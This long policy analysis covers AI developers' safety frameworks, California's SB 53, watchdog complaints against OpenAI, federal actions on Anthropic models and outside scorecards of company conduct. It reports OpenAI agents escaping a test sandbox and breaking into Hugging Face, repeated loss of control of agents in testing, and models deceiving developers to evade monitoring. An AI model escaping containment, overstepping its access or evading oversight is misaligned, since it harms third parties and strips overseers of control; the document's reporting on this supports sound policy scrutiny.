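The objection that follows most directly from Anthropic's own argument is that if no company can safely hold back alone, a rule should bind them all. Anthropic itself writes in the policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's case for safety. Karnofsky replies that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund acknowledge the difficult politics but think Anthropic still does too little, given its own reasoning. *Democratic governance of frontier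 AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, makes a similar case to Anthropic's. It calls for the leading developers to act together and for governments to "shift incentives" and make compliance easier to monitor. Karnofsky may be right that sufficient regulation is unlikely, but its chances depend partly on how hard companies like his push for it.

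## California turns published frameworks into legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't. But the companies still write the frameworks themselves, so disputes under the law soon become arguments about what a company's framework commits it to.

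### Which companies and dangers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers.

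Because SB 53 sets a fixed threshold for computing power, OpenAI could not simply repeat its 2025 argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". It would have to argue that it had used too little computing power to meet the threshold. Companies rarely publish that figure, so outsiders may be unable to check it. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends updates to the definitions each year.

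The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

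Information doesn't count towards this risk if the public can already find it elsewhere, unless the only other sources are AI models of this general kind. A company therefore can't argue that its answers about pathogens fall outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. This rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument, but it doesn't stop a company from citing its rivals in its own framework as a reason for weaker safeguards.

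### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The legislature did not set the thresholds itself or require outside testing. A company could meet this part of the law by clearly describing modest plans.

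If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI's removal of its last numerical limits in June 2026 looks like a material change. Zhu found no published account of the removal, so xAI may have missed the deadline.

The law also sets a deadline, which the White House commitments lacked. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's with Grok 4 would both have broken this rule had it been in force, assuming the models passed the computing threshold. The law was in force in July 2026, when xAI released Grok 4.5 six days before its card. If that model passed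 the threshold and xAI had published no other report, xAI missed the legal deadline.

Google's "experimental" label could still matter under the new law, which does not count a model as "deployed" if outsiders are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it. That exemption would be hard to apply to a model that Google had opened to all its free users.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about their own management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other things, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

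### Incidents that the state does and does not hear about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

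The law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without killing or injuring anyone. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state, partly because the law excludes the kind of test it was running. The exclusion is a weaker reason than the absence of injuries, because it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure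 hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this raised the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had supported only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

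Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI company, objected that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition and would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The $500 million threshold would exempt these small companies unless lawmakers lowered it, so much of his objection does not apply. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. OpenAI made the request when California's legislative session was almost over, and there is no public sign that lawmakers adopted it.

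### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report, with reasonable cause, a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

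These rules protect only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, though other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The rules also cover only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with relevant responsibilities. This part of the Act does not protect an employee who takes the same concern to a journalist or posts it on X. *A Right to Warn* had called for some protection for public disclosures like these.

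### Who enforces the law, and at what price

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the fines, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and added the good-faith exemption.

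The state also has no routine way to find out whether a company has followed its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That prediction has held up so far. Since the law took effect, the two known complaints that a developer broke its framework have both come from The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had reviewed the Seoul promises.

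New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Most of the act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so only California's law has been tested so far.

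### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

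OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. The company explained in the model's system card that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model had both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and was relying on substitutes.

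The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world in completing long tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified any ambiguity before the release. If a company may decide what its promise means in the same document that announces the product, it has a lot of freedom to conclude that it kept the promise.

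The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There has been no public ruling on the complaint.

### The September complaint about GPT-5.6 and Astra

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each of these dangers except manipulation. A model in the second tier for loss of control does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. In the third tier, overseers cannot reliably catch a model that is escaping their control, even by reading its reasoning.

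OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that none of their system cards placed the model in a tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, and objected mainly to the lack of a risk assessment for loss of control. The table gives the details for Astra.

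| Danger | What OpenAI says it does | What SB 53 requires at release | What OpenAI published with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and defines three tiers | A summary of the assessment and its results | A "Critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | The same | An evaluation under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
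| Harmful manipulation | Calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no tiers | Only that OpenAI follow its own framework, because manipulation is not one of the law's catastrophic risks | No tier |
| Loss of control | Estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and defines three tiers that are mostly "exploratory" | A summary of the assessment and its results | More than 25 pages on how well overseers can monitor the model, but no tier and, according to The Midas Project, no risk assessment |

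The missing tiers are the weaker part of the complaint. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had said it would assign every model a tier for each danger, but in the framework OpenAI says only that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not clearly promise to publish them. For weapons and cyberattacks, the omission is also mostly of labels. A reader can work out roughly where Astra belongs, because the second tier for biology repeats OpenAI's definition of "High" almost word for word and the third tier for cyberattacks closely matches "Critical".

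Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no general category for it. OpenAI writes in the legal document that it currently does "estimate the severity and probability of harm" from this danger. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the model. If it didn't, it departed from its own description of what it does. OpenAI's best defense is that the pages on monitoring are the summary. Those pages are relevant, since the tiers depend partly on whether a model can evade monitoring, but they don't include OpenAI's estimate of how likely people are to lose control of Astra or how bad that would be.

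OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This explains why the cards use the older ratings, but it doesn't address the complaint about loss of control, which is included in the document OpenAI chose to count under California law. The good-faith exemption wouldn't help much either, because it applies to misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

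The complaint appears to be unresolved, with no public sign of a fine or lawsuit based on it. Even if the Attorney General agreed with The Midas Project about all three releases and treated each as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic keep two frameworks

Anthropic was the first to separate its legal compliance document from its voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. That policy would describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

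Both companies give practical reasons for the split. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by a number of casualties or an amount of damage, while Anthropic's voluntary policy addresses the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic writes there that it wants to keep the text focused and handle legal definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's legal document also serves as the public summary of its framework that it must publish under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

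Keeping a promise outside the legal framework also makes it harder to enforce, an obvious advantage that neither company mentions. Anthropic keeps its Risk Reports, its roadmap of safety goals, its arrangements for outside review and its promise to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards in its voluntary policy. OpenAI's rule about halting development of a "Critical" model is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company is now rewriting, but not in its legal document. The legal document also omits the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a rival, so the split has removed a lenient provision as well as strict promises.

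A company may not be able to fully separate its voluntary policy from its compliance framework. The Act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies arguably fit this definition. The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow every document that fits, whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements also applies wherever a developer makes them. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy on a catastrophic risk, it could face a fine even though the policy isn't its compliance framework.

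### Whether legal force leads companies to promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If a developer promises to keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50%, a measured rate of 72% shows that it broke the promise, as happened with xAI in 2025. If it promises only to keep risks acceptable, a breach is much harder to prove. Because the law sets so few minimum standards, a company would lose nothing by choosing the vaguer wording, and a careful lawyer would recommend it.

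Some of what companies have done fits this prediction. OpenAI's legal framework is full of qualified language, such as that it "may" ask certain things of outside experts. xAI dropped its last numerical limits six months after the law took effect, but it had dropped others before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge to pause is poor evidence for the prediction, because the pledge was in a policy the company had already separated from its legal framework.

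A large developer covered by California's SB 53 must publish a framework even if it would prefer to publish nothing. Anthropic argues that because of the law, companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" when competition intensifies. This is true of the compliance frameworks, since a company must publish and justify material changes to them, but not of voluntary policies kept outside the law. A company can still openly abandon a commitment in its compliance framework.

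Legal force has probably made the legal documents more cautious than the voluntary ones. It is much less certain that companies now promise less in total, since many were weakening their frameworks before SB 53 existed. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting some minimum tests or thresholds themselves, so that a company could not lower its legal risk by writing a weaker framework.

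### What California's suit against OpenAI rests on

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its first page. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. SB 53 is not one of those grounds, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention it.

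The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, even though it knew the test environment was flawed. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material. The state still has to prove these allegations.

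The choice of older laws makes sense because SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Its penalty section also provides only for fines, while Bonta is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it works. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a claim under SB 53 could in principle become part of the case. But the argument in the introduction doesn't need one, because it rests on what OpenAI told the public and on the danger it allegedly created.

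In the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" while reassuring its customers and the public about its safeguards. If a court accepts that this misled people, a company could be liable for breaking a safety promise whether or not the promise was in its compliance framework. Developers might then keep their promises more carefully. They might also make fewer of them, and the incentive to be vague would extend to every public statement about safety.

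### Washington's voluntary framework and the order to Anthropic

The federal government took a different approach. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order calls this a "voluntary framework" and expressly does not create a licence requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

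Ten days later, the government used a different power, an export-control directive, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said this forced it to switch the models off for every customer, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

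The directive and the voluntary framework have separate legal bases, and the directive was not a penalty for refusing to join the framework. But other developers had seen what the government could do to a model that worried it. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government, but said this should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the programme as a licensing regime in all but name.

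Critics disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model seriously alarmed officials and saw the order as part of a long feud over Anthropic's limits on military use. The government cited national security, and the models' hacking abilities make that concern plausible. Without published criteria, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

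SB 53 sets written duties for developers and a maximum fine, which they can contest in court, but it does not let California block a release. The federal government took two models off the market within days of announcing a voluntary framework, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without a published text, the public cannot check whether a developer is following the framework.

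## How well companies have kept their commitments, by outside scores

Three outside groups have scored AI companies on their safety commitments. One assessed whether companies kept their promises to the White House, and the average score was 53%, based on public evidence. Another rated the quality of companies' safety frameworks, and the median score was 18%. The third graded how responsibly companies behave overall, and none got better than a C+. The results look inconsistent because the groups measured different things.

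### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own material, published by 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

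OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

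Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies without models that generate sound or pictures received full scores. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 23%, because it lists Palantir's score as 0% in one place and 100% in another. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero either way. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves.

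The average score for public reporting was 64%. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps to market the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations. Google scored 86%, but three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

Missing evidence lowers these scores, but the researchers also raised some of them by grading leniently. Where a commitment was vague, they gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. For example, Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

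Wang and colleagues also noticed that the White House changed the scope of the commitments in September 2023. The July text referred to the industry frontier, while the new text covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. A company could no longer exempt a model because a rival had a stronger one, but it could still exempt any model that wasn't more powerful than its own best.

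### The quality of the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared what twelve published frameworks commit companies to do with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The study used 65 weighted criteria in four equally important areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

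Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so these percentages are not comparable to school exam marks. It is more useful to compare them with the score of a framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion, which would be 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new practices, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

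Vague wording lowered many scores and makes compliance hard to judge. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing when a model proves dangerous, it can pause, decide against pausing, or never consider it, and still comply with the text. Many thresholds are also vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" usually came without any condition that an outsider could check.

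Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it wrote only "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that could review its decisions, but later replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". This makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether the responsible body approved a release.

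The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well on capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

### General conduct

The broadest assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Besides safety promises, the indicators include test results, lawsuits over harm to users, military work and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering only the domains they knew well and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

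| Company | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not assessed | F |

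Small differences in score can change a grade. The Future of Life Institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute's two-page summary gives OpenAI a C, but one passage of the full report gives it a C+.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more internal and external testing, and rewards for finding flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised it for gaps in its dangerous-capability evaluations and for having no body to oversee safety decisions. They also cited reports that Grok had generated large amounts of child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of real people, and they gave xAI a failing grade for current harms.

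Part of xAI's fall may reflect a change in the index. The institute had added two indicators to that domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and had not graded xAI on either before. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey this time, though it had in the past.

Because the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, OpenAI's lead in the domain of risk assessment predates its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

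No newer edition has appeared. The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition on 2 December 2026, a year after the institute announced the previous one (Cumming, 2025). SaferAI keeps its own ratings of the frameworks and last updated them in July 2026.

### Moving goalposts

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all pledged in some form to pause if a model came too close to a danger threshold, whatever others did. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or voided those pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this "moving goalpost", and it is their most serious finding.

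The case is clearest for Anthropic, which dropped its pledge, and Meta, which now allows itself to keep developing a model at critical risk. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found support for this in the September 2025 version, which newly allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

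The finding is weakest for OpenAI. A reviewer pointed to the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a rival, but the company's framework still requires a halt at the "Critical" level. OpenAI also paused some of its training in August 2026, after the institute had finished grading.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic gave up its pledge, so the dates don't support the claim if it means that Anthropic started the trend. The reviewer may instead have meant that people now find it harder to believe any company's framework, but the grades can't be used to test that.

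Anyone can check the main finding without trusting the reviewers by comparing the old and new texts. Louis Zhu's comparison also supports it.

Weakening commitments also distorts scores for keeping them. A company that deletes a strict rule can no longer break it, so its score may improve even if its safety practices stay the same or get worse. Its score for the quality of the framework would fall, which is one reason to read the two scores together.

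### How one company can score high and low

xAI's promise to publish safety information shows how far the measures can diverge. Stelling and colleagues gave its August 2025 framework 75% on the criterion for publicly disclosing risks, level with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the top. Google DeepMind got 25%, because its framework doesn't commit it to publishing system cards.

xAI never signed the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues did not score it. But suppose they had asked whether it had published safety evaluations for Grok 4. On 19 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, the answer would have been no, and xAI would have scored zero. The next day xAI published its model card and would have earned the full point. A yes-or-no question about whether a report exists cannot record that it came late.

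The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing in general, whereas xAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criterion. The Institute's grade covers ten indicators, including whether a company signed the EU code, so it doesn't measure system cards alone. Still, xAI's 75% score for its disclosure promise is, by itself, a poor guide to how the company handled Grok 4.

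The table gives the overall results for companies that appear in at least two of the assessments.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises | Quality of framework | General conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not assessed |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not assessed |
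| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not assessed |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not assessed |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The companies' rankings can be compared across columns, but their percentages cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in every column. Meta scores slightly higher than Google for the quality of its framework, because it describes its threat scenarios more explicitly and Google relies more on words like "may". Meta does much worse on conduct, where reviewers also counted two matters unrelated to the quality of its framework, a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and its enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

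### How far the objections hold

All of these scores rely on public documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A careful company that publishes little may therefore score below a careless one that writes well. This problem is serious for scores on the security of model weights and on companies' internal use of models, because outsiders see very little of either. It matters much less for promises to publish, because a missing report shows that the company broke its promise. It hardly affects SaferAI's scores, as long as readers treat them as judgements of the written frameworks.

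The institute's reviewers also have known views. Axios noted that several of them, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February 2026. The indicators also reflect a point of view. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models well.

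These views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank. They should matter most in the existential safety domain, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies failed it, and none got better than a D+. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise to a B- and OpenAI's to a C+, but the ranking would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are almost tied, might swap places. The other two assessments, by different scorers, also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. SaferAI's agreement is slightly weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety frameworks domain.

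Four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. Not answering lowers a company's score, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators. It can also leave out evidence that might raise the score. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies that they had not published in full. Still, Alibaba avoided an F without answering. It scored 0.87, close to the 0.88 of Z.ai, which did answer. The three companies that failed could have submitted evidence in their favour, so the missing answers are a better reason to doubt the details of their grades than to dismiss the grades altogether.

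Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open models has some merit for one indicator, which asks whether a company protects its safeguards from further training. But Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance, where its openness is no excuse. Alibaba and Z.ai, which are also known for open models, both got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes this indicator. With the same grade there, Mistral's overall score would have risen to at most 0.67, which is still an F.

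### What nobody can yet measure

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) found that there was still an "evidence gap" about how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments. It also found too little evidence on what stops companies from meeting them fully and on how companies fit the frameworks into the rest of their risk management.

Their judgement is not entirely independent of the assessments. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the report's chapters, White House study co-author Rishi Bommasani helped write the report, and Stuart Russell was a senior adviser. But people who produce scores have little reason to exaggerate how much the scores leave out, which makes the admission more credible.

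Audits could fill part of the gap, because an auditor with access to a company's records could check whether the company ran the tests it described and who approved a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors may publish. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks a zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

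## Whether one company's departure weakens the standard for the rest

When an AI developer departs from a safety convention and faces few consequences, other developers may expect less of one another and then do less themselves. The events of 2025 and 2026 only partly support this claim. Within about 14 months of each other, four leading developers loosened their promises to hold back dangerous models. But companies also began to publish safety reports sooner, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training.

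One company's departure weakens the standard for the rest only if it leads them to do less than they would have done otherwise. A later lapse by a second company doesn't establish this, because both may have responded to the same pressure. In July 2024, before any of the departures discussed here, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their frameworks "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting The Midas Project's findings, they reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. If they were right, each company would have lapsed even if the others had not.

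### Two kinds of expectation

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people tend to follow a social norm when they believe both that enough others will follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it too. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

Suppose a manager at an AI company is deciding whether to delay a launch until the system card is ready. The manager may be sure that governments, researchers and even rivals think every major model should have one. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card gave the manager no reason to change that belief, but it should have lowered the manager's estimate of how often companies publish on time. Because there are only a handful of companies at the frontier, one lapse is a large share of the evidence.

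Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, tested whether people are influenced more by what they expect others to do or by what they think others believe is right when the two conflict. They used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to share with a second player, who has no say. The researchers shifted dictators' expectations towards either fairness or selfishness. When the two kinds of expectation conflicted, what dictators expected other dictators to do significantly predicted their own choice. What they thought other dictators believed was right had no significant effect after controlling for what they expected them to do.

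If companies behave like the dictators in the experiment, a visible lapse could do damage that statements about good practice would not repair. But the dictators were individuals dividing a sum of money, and they weren't competing with one another. An AI company makes decisions through executives, lawyers and safety staff, and it faces the same rivals, reporters and regulators repeatedly. The experiment is a good reason to consider what companies expect their rivals to do, but it can't show how much one company's lapse changes another's behaviour.

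A watchdog group that says every AI company breaks its promises may convince the next company that nobody keeps them. Boaz Barak avoided this problem when he criticized xAI. He listed four developers that did publish model cards, so xAI could see what its rivals were doing as well as what they thought it should do.

### The departures in order

The table lists the main departures, what other developers did next, and what else might explain the sequence.

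| Date | Departure | What other developers did next | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one 20 days later | Pressure to release quickly |
| 14–15 April 2025 | OpenAI declines to publish a card for GPT-4.1 and adds its competitor clause | xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July, and Google made room for an argument about rivals' models in September | Competition |
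| 9 July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a card | Google and OpenAI later published sooner and in more detail | Criticism, and new laws in California and the EU |
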